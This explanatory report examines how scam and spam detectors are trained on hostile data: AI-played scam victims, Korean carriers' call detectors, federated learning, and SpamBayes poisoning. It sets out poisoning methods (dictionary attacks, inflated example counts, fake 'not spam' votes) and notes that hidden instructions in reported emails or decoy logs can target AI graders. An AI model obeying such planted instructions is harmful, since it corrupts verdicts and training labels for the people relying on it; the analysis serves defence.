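Training a detector on only the scammer's words stops it from learning to recognise the AI victim's voice, but the AI victim still influences those words because scammers answer its questions.

CYBERA's AI victims often repeated phrases such as "let me know where to send the money", so many of the account numbers in those logs were given to an unusually helpful victim. A more hesitant person might have received reassurance, threats or a fake contract first. CHATTERBOX's fake payment failures encourage scammers to list one method after another, and its refusal of gift cards steers them towards banks and cryptocurrency. A model trained on these logs could overestimate how often scammers offer several payment methods and underestimate how often they settle for gift cards.

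The choice of persona also affects what scammers reveal. The security company Netcraft runs a similar service, and when it introduced Italian personas it began to collect more Italian bank accounts, according to Dark Reading's *AI Chatbot Fools Scammers and Scores Money Laundering Intel*. The mix of countries in such logs therefore partly reflects where Netcraft placed its personas, not just which countries' banks scammers prefer.

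Changing the language model can have a similar effect. Spokoyny and colleagues first tried models from OpenAI and Meta, whose replies were so wordy and unnatural that some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The final deployment used DeepSeek-V3 for the first half and Kimi-K2-Instruct for the second. A change in scammers' behaviour halfway through could therefore be a reaction to the new model.

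This influence can also be useful. Researchers can't ask real victims to invent obstacles, but they can have an AI victim tell a random half of the scammers that it has no Android phone. Any later difference between the two groups shows how scammers adapt. Spokoyny and colleagues propose inserting such obstacles. To train on these conversations, a developer would need to store the AI victim's instructions with each log, so that it is clear which obstacle was used.

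### What an operator's edit teaches

When an operator rewrites a draft, the original and the rewrite form the kind of comparison preference tuning uses. A draft sent unchanged is less informative because there may be no alternative to compare it with. CHATTERBOX's operators can choose among several drafts, which can produce comparisons even without an edit. Neither paper reports training a model on these decisions.

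An operator's choice mainly shows what the operator thought would work or what seemed safe to send. Operators never learn how the scammer would have answered the version they didn't send. If operators prefer direct requests for account numbers, a model trained on their choices will make more of those requests, even if they lead cautious scammers to leave.

The model could also learn which draft lengths get accepted. CYBERA's operators accepted 72.8% of drafts between 51 and 200 characters long, but only 0.4% of shorter ones and 2.1% of those over 500 characters. A model could greatly improve its acceptance rate by writing medium-length emails, without getting any better at talking to scammers.

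The overall acceptance rate is uncertain. Siadati and colleagues report that operators sent 69% of drafts unchanged, but they also write that operators accepted fewer than half without change. Their breakdown of edits by size is consistent with the lower figure, since it covers about 58% of drafts and leaves 42% unchanged. Perhaps one count included changes to spacing or punctuation and the other did not. A developer who treated every such change as a rejection would teach the model to avoid replies that operators had no objection to.

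Siadati and colleagues suggest that sending a draft unchanged may be a sign of a successful conversation. Operators sent 51.5% of drafts unchanged in conversations that produced payment details, and 33.2% in the others. But a cooperative scammer makes the next email easier to write, so operators may accept more drafts because the conversation is already going well. CYBERA could test whether edits help by letting operators edit drafts as usual, then randomly sending either the original or the edited version. Comparing the scammers' replies would provide a better training label than the operator's opinion alone.

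### When a scammer names an innocent person's account

Suppose a scammer realises he is writing to an AI posing as a victim. When it asks where to send the money, he gives the account number of a shopkeeper who once reported him to the police. The log contains account details, so the conversation counts as a success. The company passes the number to a bank, which blocks payments to the shopkeeper or freezes the account. If the bank also trains a fraud model on the account, the shopkeeper's ordinary takings and rent payments serve as an example of mule-account activity.

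A scammer who gives false account details to a real victim loses the payment, so he has little reason to lie unless he is fairly sure that no money is coming. False details may be uncommon today and become more common as scammers get better at recognising AI victims. Neither paper measures how often they occur. In the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, the scammer loses one of his 50 mule accounts each time an AI victim obtains one, whereas he would lose nothing by giving away a stranger's account.

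Even a correct account number can lead to an innocent person, so a label such as "mule account" can be accurate and still mislead a bank about the account's owner. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3358142*, a decision on a British complaint, concerns an HSBC customer whose account a scammer had used. The bank didn't believe her explanation, and she no longer had the messages from the person who had deceived her. The ombudsman concluded that she was an innocent victim who hadn't known she was acting as a money mule.

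The checks in the two papers mostly concern who is talking. CYBERA took email addresses from sources that made it confident the addresses belonged to scammers. It promptly shared what it learned with law enforcement and financial institutions, including through FS-ISAC, an industry group for exchanging threat information. Siadati and colleagues describe no check that a disclosed account belonged to the scam.

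CHATTERBOX's operators had to approve the first ten exchanges with each contact and ended any conversation that wasn't clearly a scam. Spokoyny and colleagues removed contact details from the transcripts and did not try to identify individual scammers. Their paper doesn't describe any check of payment details. Such a check matters less for a study of tactics than for a service that sends account numbers to banks.

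BeeSafe AI is such a service, and says it trains models on its bots' conversations with attackers. Two of CHATTERBOX's lead authors, Daniel Spokoyny and Nikolai Vogler, founded it with the security researcher Ariana Mirian. The company says in its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator that these models continually learn about deception and manipulation. It also claims tens of thousands of conversations and thousands of mule accounts. The profile gives no test results for the trained models.

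A conversation proves only that a scammer gave a certain account number, not that the account is his, and a scammer who has recognised the AI victim may give false details. BeeSafe nevertheless calls its information "ground truth" because it comes directly from attackers. Netcraft similarly says that details from fraudsters ensure "minimal false positives". Recorded Future sells CYBERA's data, and its page *The Money Mule Solution* describes the accounts as verified through direct engagement.

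Many people could be at risk. According to Recorded Future, CYBERA collected more than 16,000 mule accounts in the second half of 2025. If 1% were wrongly identified, about 160 accounts would belong to people who had nothing to do with a scam.

Some safeguards from other areas of security could help. The logs of decoy computer systems contain text written by intruders, which may include instructions to the AI that reads them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends keeping that text separate from what the service provider recorded. A scam log could likewise store an email's time and receiving address as facts, and the account number as the scammer's claim. *AuthRank* (2025) proposes scoring the credibility of sources to counter false reports in threat intelligence. When an AI plays the victim, the source is always a suspected criminal, so a useful score would have to depend on evidence from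 elsewhere.

CYBERA encountered one account in 25 separate conversations between September and December 2025. This repetition may be evidence that the account is real if the scammers were unrelated, but a single gang could give the same false number each time.

The bank that holds the account can make a stronger check by looking for payments from people who later reported a scam. A scammer could fake this evidence too, but only by sending a real victim's money to the stranger and losing it.

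## Scam detectors trained on phone calls

The scam detectors that South Korean phone companies offer were trained on calls between scammers and real people. Unlike CYBERA's AI victims, these people had not been told to ask for an account number. Some of them presumably paid, so the recordings may also show how scams end.

South Koreans call phone scams voice phishing. Losses in the country rose by about 47% in 2025, to 1.26 trillion won (roughly $900 million), according to police figures in ZDNet Korea's *SKT, 지난해 AI로 보이스피싱 11억건 차단* (2026).

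### Who supplied the recordings

The Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing* describes how six South Korean ministries and agencies agreed in June 2024 on a way to give companies real scam calls. Victims send recordings to the Financial Supervisory Service, which passes them to the National Forensic Service to remove personal details before any company receives the data. SK Telecom was due to get about 21,000 calls as text, to fine-tune a small language model that runs on the customer's phone.

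KT trained its detector on more than 25,000 recordings in a project with the same forensic service, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Announces 1 Trillion Won Investment... AI to Block Phishing and Spam*. GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025) reports that LG Uplus got its calls from the forensic service and the police. Samsung used about 30,000 items from the same two agencies for the detector built into its phones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Filters Voice Phishing and Spam*.

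The four detectors have therefore probably learned from many of the same calls. If victims rarely record or report a particular scam, all four may miss it, and a script that gets past one detector may well get past the others.

The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, handled different kinds of data separately:

- **Call transcripts.** The commission advised on how to remove personal details under the 2024 agreement.
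- **Criminals' voices.** Since July 2025, KT has also compared callers' voices with those of reported scammers. Removing the identity from a voice would defeat the purpose, so KT needed the commission's approval and launched the feature in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a service that existing rules may not allow. The Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition and Deep Voice* reports that the forensic service spent about ten months preparing the voices.
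- **Calling patterns.** A ruling in July 2025 let KT and LG Uplus train models on the call and message patterns of known scam numbers, then tell banks whether a customer had been in contact with a similar number. SK Telecom had passed the same review in September 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Mobile Carriers Use AI Technology to Prevent Voice Phishing Scams* describes a service based on call records, not on what people said.

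In August 2026, 박 reported in *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집 …보이스피싱 탐지 고도화* that LG Uplus had begun to collect original call audio from consenting users of its call app, ixi-O. The company had previously trained only on transcripts of their calls.

Collecting calls from app users also gives attackers a new way to plant fake ones. An attacker may need only two phones and the app to get a fake call into LG Uplus's collection, whereas getting one into the forensic service's collection requires filing a false report with a financial regulator. LG Uplus could still reject the fake call or label it correctly.

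### What the accuracy figures measure

KT reported that its detector was 90.3% accurate after the first two months. The figure is based on 1,528 calls the detector flagged, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. Of these, 392 came from numbers on a police blacklist or from people impersonating prosecutors or police. KT acknowledged some false positives in calls about bills and payments, but Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* notes that KT did not give a rate.

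A sample of flagged calls contains none of the scams that the detector missed, so it can show only the detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. If the 90.3% figure is precision, about 1,380 of the 1,528 calls were scams, and KT must have had other evidence that the roughly 988 calls not among the 392 were scams.

KT later reported 91.6% for the first half of 2025, when it analysed 14.6 million calls, and 97.2% for the fourth quarter (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*). Over the whole year, KT analysed more than 46.8 million calls and estimated that it had prevented 3,000 scams.

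These percentages can't be the share of all calls the detector judged correctly. An error rate of 2.8% would mean about 1.3 million wrong judgements in 46.8 million calls. Even if there were ten times as many scams as KT says it prevented, a detector that never warned anybody would be right more than 99.9% of the time. KT probably measured its later figures on flagged calls too, or on a separate test set it hasn't described. The rise from 90.3% to 97.2% may reflect a better detector, or only a change in which calls KT could check.

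LG Uplus reports 95%, but GSMA names no test set for that figure. GSMA's two accounts of the system also disagree about how much it detects. One gives about 5,500 detections a month. The other, *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, gives an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month, and 5,500 is instead its count of artificially altered voices in a single month. In its summary of 2025, SK Telecom reports blocking about 1.1 billion calls and texts, but that total doesn't show how often it was right to block them.

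*KT moves to bolster telecom security, using AI to detect voice phishing* (Kim, 2026) reported that in November 2026 KT's detector also began analysing the caller's pace and tone. These might expose a scammer who has changed his script. But if KT's scam calls and harmless calls come from different sources, the detector could partly learn to tell them apart by the sound of the line, as may have happened in the Korean experiment with actors.

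False positives matter more now that banks also receive the warnings. LG Uplus passes them to Woori Bank while the customer may still be on the phone, according to The Korea Times' *LG Uplus, Woori Bank team up to spot voice phishing calls* (2026). The bank then watches the account more closely and may ask for extra proof of identity if a suspicious transfer follows. Under KT's arrangement with K-Bank, a warning can lead to a block on withdrawals.

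### What Google discloses

Google's Scam Detection listens to calls on Pixel phones in 12 countries, and Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced its extension to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. Google has published very little about how it trained the feature. Its help page *Use Scam Detection* says the feature is based on "the corpus of knowledge about how scammers scam victims", and *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* adds that Google consulted financial institutions about the scams their customers face. Neither page mentions recordings of real calls. Google also reports that Gemini Nano, its small language model for phones, did better than other models in testing, but gives no error rates.

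Google says the phone analyses the call itself and neither stores the audio or transcript nor sends them anywhere. A scammer therefore can't poison the detector by calling Pixel owners. But when a user taps "Not a scam", Google also has no recording of the call to retrain the detector on.

With text messages, by contrast, Google trains its AI models on conversations that users report in Google Messages. It receives the last ten incoming messages from a reported conversation, but not the user's replies. A separate Google help page says that the company may briefly process the contents of unencrypted messages and use the resulting signals to improve its models. The Stack's *Google's anti-scam AI will analyse your texts and calls* reports that Google, when asked about this policy, said it sends only user-flagged messages to its servers for training.

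Ten messages are enough to capture a fake delivery notice but not a slow scam. CHATTERBOX conversations averaged 44 messages, perhaps half of them from the scammer. A report of a conversation that long would leave out more than half of the scammer's messages, including the friendly opening that a detector would need to recognise to warn the user early.

### Scoring a conversation as it unfolds

*Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that learns from chats without collecting them. Its detector scores each text message from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a scam.

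The system then has to combine the scores. It could add them up, but fifty innocent messages with a score of 0.05 each would come to 2.5, more than a short scam with two messages at 0.9. The alternative is a running average that favours recent messages:

new average = *φ* × latest score + (1 − *φ*) × previous average

The weight *φ* is 2/(*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of messages from the suspected scammer. With four messages it is 0.4. Suppose someone sends two harmless-looking messages, then asks for a bank transfer and insists on it:

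| Message | Score | Calculation | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | first score | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.14 | 0.404 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.404 | 0.602 |

The ordinary average of the four scores is 0.5, so the running average reacts more strongly to the change. But the weight shrinks as the conversation gets longer, to about 0.095 with 20 messages. If the first 18 messages score 0.1 and the last two score 0.9, the running average ends at about 0.25, whereas a fixed weight of 0.4 would bring it to 0.61. A scammer could exploit this by chatting for a while before mentioning money, as pig-butchering scammers already do.

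Hossain and colleagues partly compensate by adding a separate score for the whole conversation, including the user's replies. When the total passes a threshold, the system warns the user and, with the user's consent, brings in an AI playing the victim to continue the chat. If the risk later changes enough, the user decides whether to stop, continue or report the conversation.

The researchers tested detection on four sets of synthetic conversations, including the calls between AI agents described earlier. Two small neural networks were almost perfect. The larger language models, which can also write the AI victim's replies, were much less consistent. LlamaGuard2, a safety classifier from Meta fine-tuned for the task, made no errors on one set but flagged 70% to 84% of the harmless conversations in the other three. This difference suggests that the results depend heavily on how each set was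 made. Because all the conversations were synthetic, the results also can't show how well the detectors would work on real scams.

### Training across phones

In this design, phones train a shared model through federated learning. A server sends them the current model, and each phone trains it on its own conversations and sends back only the resulting change in the parameters. Google uses federated technology to improve suggested replies in Google Messages, though it doesn't say that it uses this for scam detection.

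The server combines the changes by federated averaging, which gives more weight to phones with more examples:

change to the shared model = sum over all phones of (*N*ₖ/*N*) × Δₖ

*N*ₖ is the number of examples on phone *k*, *N* is the total for all phones, and Δₖ is the change that phone *k* sends. The paper's formula subtracts this average from the model instead of adding it. That would undo the phones' training, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.

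The server never sees the conversations, so it can't check how many examples a phone has. Suppose 99 phones report 100 examples each and one reports 10,000, a number its owner may have invented. That phone gets 10,000/19,900 of the weight, or just over half.

A simple defence is to cap the number of examples that count towards a phone's weight. With a cap of 100, the phone's weight falls to 1%. But its owner can multiply the change by 100, which cancels out the cap. The server therefore also needs to limit the size of each phone's change and scale down any that exceed the limit.

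Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with one that extreme values can't move far. Suppose five phones send changes of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 5 for the same parameter. The ordinary average is 1.024, almost all of it due to one phone. The median, or middle value, is 0.03. Another option is to drop the highest and lowest values before averaging, which gives about 0.033.

These defences work only while attackers control a minority of the phones, and one person can imitate many phones by running many copies of an app. The defences can also hide a new scam, as removing odd training examples can, because the first few phones to encounter the scam may have little effect on a median until it has spread.

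Robust averaging also would not stop a scammer who poisons the conversations instead of the phones, for example with the copied bank warnings described earlier. If most phones receive one and store it as a scam, they will send similar changes, and the median will include the error.

Hossain and colleagues did not test any of this in their federated experiments. They simulated ten phones over 30 rounds of training, with no attempts to poison the model. They set out to prevent two attacks on federated learning, and in both, an attacker tries to reconstruct a user's private data from the changes a phone sends.

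The researchers use differential privacy to protect against those attacks. The phone limits the size of its change and adds random noise, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular conversation was in the training data. The researchers compared training without noise, with a little noise and with much more. The AI victim's replies stayed about as engaging in all three cases, with final scores of about 0.80. Its score for leaking personal details was low throughout, but it ended higher with noise (0.0074 and 0.0085) than without (0.0052). This score covers personal details in the replies, whereas the noise protects the changes that phones send, so the comparison is of little use for judging how well the noise works.

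The federated experiments also measured only the quality of the AI victim's replies. The paper concludes that training on the phones improves detection over time, but these results don't include detection rates.

Noise alone is a poor defence against poisoning because it has no consistent direction. Suppose a poisoned phone raises one parameter of the shared model by 0.01 every round, while noise typically moves it by 0.02, up or down at random. After 30 rounds, the phone has raised the parameter by 0.3, but the noise has typically moved it by only 0.02 × √30, or about 0.11, because the random movements partly cancel out.

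The size limit in differential privacy helps against poisoning for the same reason the server's limit does. But in this design, the phone applies both the limit and the noise before it sends anything. An attacker who modifies the app can skip both, so the server has to enforce its own limit.

If the system also uses secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the server only the combined total of the phones' changes, the server can't take a median or look for an oversized change unless the phones also prove that their changes are within the limit. Hossain and colleagues include secure aggregation in their design but later list it as a possible improvement, so it is unclear whether their experiments used it.

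### When a detector labels its own training data

A detector on millions of phones handles far more calls than people can label. The easiest solution is to store every call with the detector's own classification, scam or normal, as its label, then retrain the detector on those calls.

Suppose there are 100,000 calls, of which 1% are scams. The detector catches 80% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent calls:

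| | Flagged, stored as "scam" | Not flagged, stored as "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scam calls | 800 | 200 |
| 99,000 innocent calls | 495 | 98,505 |

The detector classifies 99.3% of all calls correctly, but 495 of its 1,295 new "scam" examples (38%) are innocent. If only 0.1% of calls were scams, about 86% of the new "scam" examples would be innocent.

The next version of the detector will train on the 200 missed scams as examples of harmless calls. They make up just 0.2% of the "normal" examples, but if most of them follow the same new script, retraining could make the detector worse at catching it.

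The wrongly flagged calls probably have something in common too. KT's false positives included calls about bills and payments. If KT stored those calls as scams, the next version would flag even more billing calls. KT planned to add companies to a list of trusted callers, which would spare their customers the warnings but would not correct the stored labels.

This could be a serious problem for the design by Hossain and colleagues, which stores flagged conversations on the phone for training. The researchers report a false positive rate of just under 20% for their preferred model, MD-Judge. At 20%, the model would flag 19,800 of the 99,000 innocent conversations. Even if it also caught all 1,000 scams, about 95% of the stored "scam" conversations would be innocent. The experiments avoided the problem because the datasets came with labels.

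When SK Telecom's detector wrongly warns about a call, the user can select "Not voice phishing". Otherwise, the app marks the number as phishing after the call, according to The Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds AI Voice Phishing Detection Feature... Immediate Alerts for Suspicious Calls*. The article doesn't connect these marks with training, but they would make poor training labels because many people ignore pop-ups. If users corrected one in five of the 495 false positives, 396 would remain, and a third of the "scam" examples would still be wrong.

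A scammer could also exploit the button that dismisses a warning by telling his victim to expect an alert from an overcautious app and asking her to dismiss it. She is still on the call because she believes him, so she may do as he asks. If her answer became a training label, the developer would store a real scam as "normal", with what looks like human confirmation. A later complaint to the bank or the police would be better evidence than her response during the call.

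Developers can avoid most of these errors by using the detector's flags only to decide which calls to check, and taking the labels from other sources. In KT's early sample, the 392 calls that came from numbers on the police blacklist or were confirmed as impersonation would make fairly reliable scam examples. The other 1,136 would stay unlabelled until more evidence arrived. But the confirmed calls come mostly from known numbers and a familiar kind of scam, so a detector trained only on them would be slow to learn new scams.

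Banks can supply some of the missing evidence. Under the July 2025 ruling on calling patterns, when KT or LG Uplus wrongly marks a number as suspicious, the error is reported back and the company uses it to improve its model. This corrects false positives, but missed scams are harder to find. In the example above, a person who listened to 1,000 randomly chosen "normal" calls would find about two scams. Victims' reports take less work to collect, but they arrive after the money has been lost.

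Waiting for such evidence slows training. SK Telecom says it adds newly discovered scam methods to its AI training the same day, according to ZDNet Korea. This helps against scripts that spread quickly but leaves little time to check whether the first reports are correct. The company could use new examples immediately for temporary warnings and add them to the permanent training set only after someone has checked them.

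### Consent to record and reuse calls

South Korean law lets people record their own calls without telling the other side, but an outsider, such as a phone company, needs consent from both sides. Victims could therefore lawfully record the scammers who called them, which made their recordings a convenient first source of training data for phone companies.

Permission to record a call doesn't settle who may train AI on the recording. South Korea's privacy law lets companies use pseudonymised data without the person's consent for statistics and scientific research, which can include commercial research. Pseudonymised data no longer identifies anyone unless it is combined with other information. The privacy commission issued revised guidelines on such data on 31 March 2026, according to Min's *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*. Original audio is harder to pseudonymise than a transcript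 because a voice can identify the speaker. LG Uplus asks its app's users for consent, but the recording also includes the voice of the person at the other end.

In the United States, federal law generally allows a recording if one person on the call consents, while California and several other states require everyone's consent for a private call. Google's detector doesn't record calls, but it beeps at the start and every few minutes afterwards to let both people know it is on. A scammer who hears the beep can hang up or choose his words more carefully.

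## Spam filters: learning from hostile senders

Developers have been retraining email filters on hostile messages for more than twenty years, much longer than phone companies have been training scam detectors. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham proposed using past mail to calculate how strongly each word indicates spam, and many developers hoped that such filters would adapt to whatever spammers tried next. Zdziarski complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) that machine learning had instead become a "cat and mouse game" between spammers and filter developers.

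Large providers no longer rely on word counts alone, so results from that period are not a guide to Gmail today. But the old filters were simple enough that we can see exactly how a hostile message changes what a filter learns.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, splits each message into tokens. Most are words, but some record other features, such as the number of recipients. From messages already labelled as spam or ordinary mail, the program counts how many of each kind contain the token. A word's raw score is

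*a*/(*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the share of the training spam that contains the word and *b* is the share of the ordinary mail that does. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" appears in 25 spam messages (0.5%) and 500 ordinary ones (10%). Its raw score is 0.5/10.5, or about 0.05. Scores near 0 point to ordinary mail and scores near 1 to spam.

A word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, would have a raw score of 1, which is a lot to conclude from one message. Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* describes a correction for rare words, which SpamBayes adopted:

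adjusted score = (*s* × *x* + *N* × raw score)/(*s* + *N*)

*N* is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the score for a word the filter has never seen, and *s* is the weight given to *x*. With *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the word seen once scores 0.75.

To classify a new message, the program takes up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines them:

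message score = (1 + *A* − *B*)/2

*A* is the probability that the same number of scores, picked at random between 0 and 1, would have a smaller product. It is high when most of the words point to spam. *B* is calculated the same way after subtracting each score from 1, so it is high when most of the words point to ordinary mail. By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ordinary if it scores 0.15 or less, as spam if it scores more than 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

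The choice of training mail matters as much as the formula. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, several people trained the filter on current spam and old ordinary mail, and it quickly learned that any message dated 2001 was ordinary.

### What ordinary words in spam do to the scores

Spammers soon began padding their messages with ordinary words. The padding lowers a message's spam score, which helps it evade the filter. If the filter then trains on the message as spam, it also raises the spam scores of those ordinary words. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review of the field, calls this "Bayesian poisoning".

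Suppose 101 new spam messages enter the training set from the earlier example, and each contains "meeting", "auditor" and a colleague's surname:

| Word | Ordinary messages with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Adjusted score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | 500 | 25, then 126 | 0.05, then 0.20 |
| "auditor" | 20 | 1, then 102 | 0.07, then 0.83 |
| the surname | 3 | 0, then 101 | 0.13, then 0.97 |

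The common word's score barely changes, because 500 ordinary messages outweigh the new spam, but the rare words now indicate spam instead of ordinary mail. A message from a colleague in which only these words count would now score 0.81 instead of 0.01, close to the cut-off for spam. The damage is greatest for the names and technical terms that best distinguish a person's real mail from everybody else's.

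### The 2008 attack on SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested how far an attacker could corrupt a filter through the messages it learns from. The attacker could write the text of a message but not its headers, and the victim always correctly labelled the attack messages "spam". Unlike most earlier attacks, which aimed to get spam into the inbox, this one aimed to keep ordinary mail out of it, so that the user would turn the filter off or search the spam folder for lost messages.

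In the main experiment, each attack message contained a whole dictionary. The researchers took 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, so that 1% of the training mail was poisoned. When the dictionary was a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of the ordinary mail in a test set it had not trained on. A spelling dictionary with more words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

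The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. With 101, the ratio would be about 3.2, so the attacker had written roughly three quarters of the text the filter learned from. A limit on message length would probably have weakened this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that an attack with fewer tokens would be harder to detect.

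The paper also describes a focused attack, which tries to block one particular message. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client could send the client spam that names the rival, its products and its employees. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases. With 100 messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The paper gives 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

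### Testing each message before training on it

One defence from the same paper, Reject On Negative Impact or RONI, measures the harm a message would do before the filter learns from it. It works as follows:

1. Pick 20 messages at random from the existing training mail to train on, and 50 to test on.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare their mistakes on the 50 test messages.
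4. Repeat this with new random picks, five times in all, and reject the new message if it makes the average result clearly worse.

The researchers tested RONI on seven kinds of dictionary message, 15 times each, and on 120 genuine spam messages. It caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the genuine spam. Adding a dictionary message made the small filter lose at least 6.8 ordinary messages on average, out of about 25 in each test, while adding a genuine spam message made it lose at most 4.4.

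The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is not very wide for such a small experiment, so RONI, like other ways of removing odd examples, might also throw out a genuine new scam. RONI also needs up to ten small training runs per message, which is practical for a filter that counts words but much less so for a large language model.

RONI failed against the focused attack because the message the attacker wanted to block had not arrived yet, so it was not among the test messages. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes focused attacks as a persistent challenge. A defender could add invented examples of mail the user must not miss, such as bids, to the test set, but would have to guess the target in advance.

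The test mail must also be clean. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes between a suspicious new batch, which the developer can compare with older mail, and poison already mixed into the original training set. If the original set is poisoned, the messages used for training and testing in RONI could both come from corrupted mail.

### Moving the cut-offs

The other defence in the 2008 paper leaves the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusts the cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ordinary mail, but it tends to raise spam scores too, so spam may still score higher. If ordinary messages now score around 0.7 and spam around 0.99, a cut-off of 0.9 still separates them, but the filter can no longer use 0.15 as the upper limit for ordinary mail.

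To find new cut-offs, the researchers trained the filter on half of the training set and scored the other half. For each possible cut-off *t*, they calculated

*g*(*t*) = spam below *t* / (spam below *t* + ordinary mail above *t*)

They set the lower cut-off where *g* was 0.05, for example where 5 spam messages scored below it and 95 ordinary messages scored above it. They set the upper cut-off where *g* was 0.95. They also tried a narrower "unsure" range, with cut-offs where *g* was 0.10 and 0.90.

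With these cut-offs, the filter never classified ordinary mail as spam at any poisoning rate tested, and it marked only a moderate amount of that mail as unsure. But even at a 1% poisoning rate, it marked almost all of the spam as unsure. The user would have to look through that spam by hand, which is close to what the attacker wanted.

### Spammers who vote "not spam"

The attacker in these experiments could not control the labels. Spammers gained this control with webmail, because providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", and spammers can open accounts too.

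Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several of his companies in 2010 over "not spam" votes in Hotmail, then its webmail service. An associate of Mizhen argued that the companies' messages could not be spam because many users had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010), Mizhen was believed to have created those users' accounts to do this.

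Spammers also used other people's accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that bots were voting "not spam" from hijacked accounts. The researchers grouped accounts by behaviour, an early form of user-level filtering, and identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised. Their reported false positive rate of 0.17% is low, but at a provider with 100 million honest users it would still mean ignoring the votes of 170,000 of them.

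Gmail faced the same attack. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to shift the filter this way. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports there were or whether any attempt let more spam through.

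He recommends three safeguards:

- **Limit each user's influence.** A provider can cap the number of examples that one user or internet address contributes, or give each further report less weight.
- **Compare the new filter with the old one.** Both can classify the same live mail while only the old one decides where it goes. A large shift in the results calls for an explanation before release.
- **Keep a "golden" test set.** Engineers collect known attacks and normal messages that any new filter must classify correctly before release.

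A cap works well against a few very active accounts. If 1,000 accounts each report 500 messages, a cap of five cuts their total from 500,000 reports to 5,000. Someone who controls 1.1 million accounts could still submit 5.5 million reports under the same cap. Bursztein notes that limits on what each account can do have contributed to a black market in accounts. The golden set has the same weakness as RONI, because it can reveal damage only to the kinds of mail it contains.

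Hotmail also had a way of collecting votes that was harder to rig. ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules* describes how Microsoft picked random messages addressed to members of a volunteer panel and asked them whether each was junk. A spammer on the panel could lie, but because he couldn't choose the messages, he would need enough accounts on the panel to be asked often about the campaign he wanted to protect. But a random sample rarely includes a new scam in its first hours, when users' own reports are most valuable. Developers who train chatbots on users' votes face a similar choice between asking about random replies and relying on the votes users volunteer.

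### How providers use reports now

Google still relies on its users to help identify spam. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls the system "machine learning powered by user feedback" and says it also uses information about the sender's internet address, domain and authentication. According to Google's current help page, marking a message as spam helps Gmail mark similar messages automatically.

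Software can now do more of the checking. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* announced a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. The model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Google doesn't explain how these reviews affect later training, but a provider that checks reports on this scale no longer has to accept each user's report as a training label.

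Microsoft treats a report more explicitly as a request for analysis. Its *Submission result definitions in Exchange Online Protection and Defender for Office 365* explains that when a business customer reports an email, the company checks whether it passed sender authentication, among other things. Microsoft uses the results to update its filtering decisions. Its *Agentic AI Phish Submission Analysis* (2025) announced that an AI agent would also grade reported phishing messages and explain its verdicts, alongside existing models and human reviewers. Administrators can dispute the verdicts.

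This makes false votes less useful, but it gives attackers another target. The AI grader has to read the reported message, and the attacker may have hidden instructions in it. A wrong verdict could become a training label. Microsoft has not published error rates for the grader.

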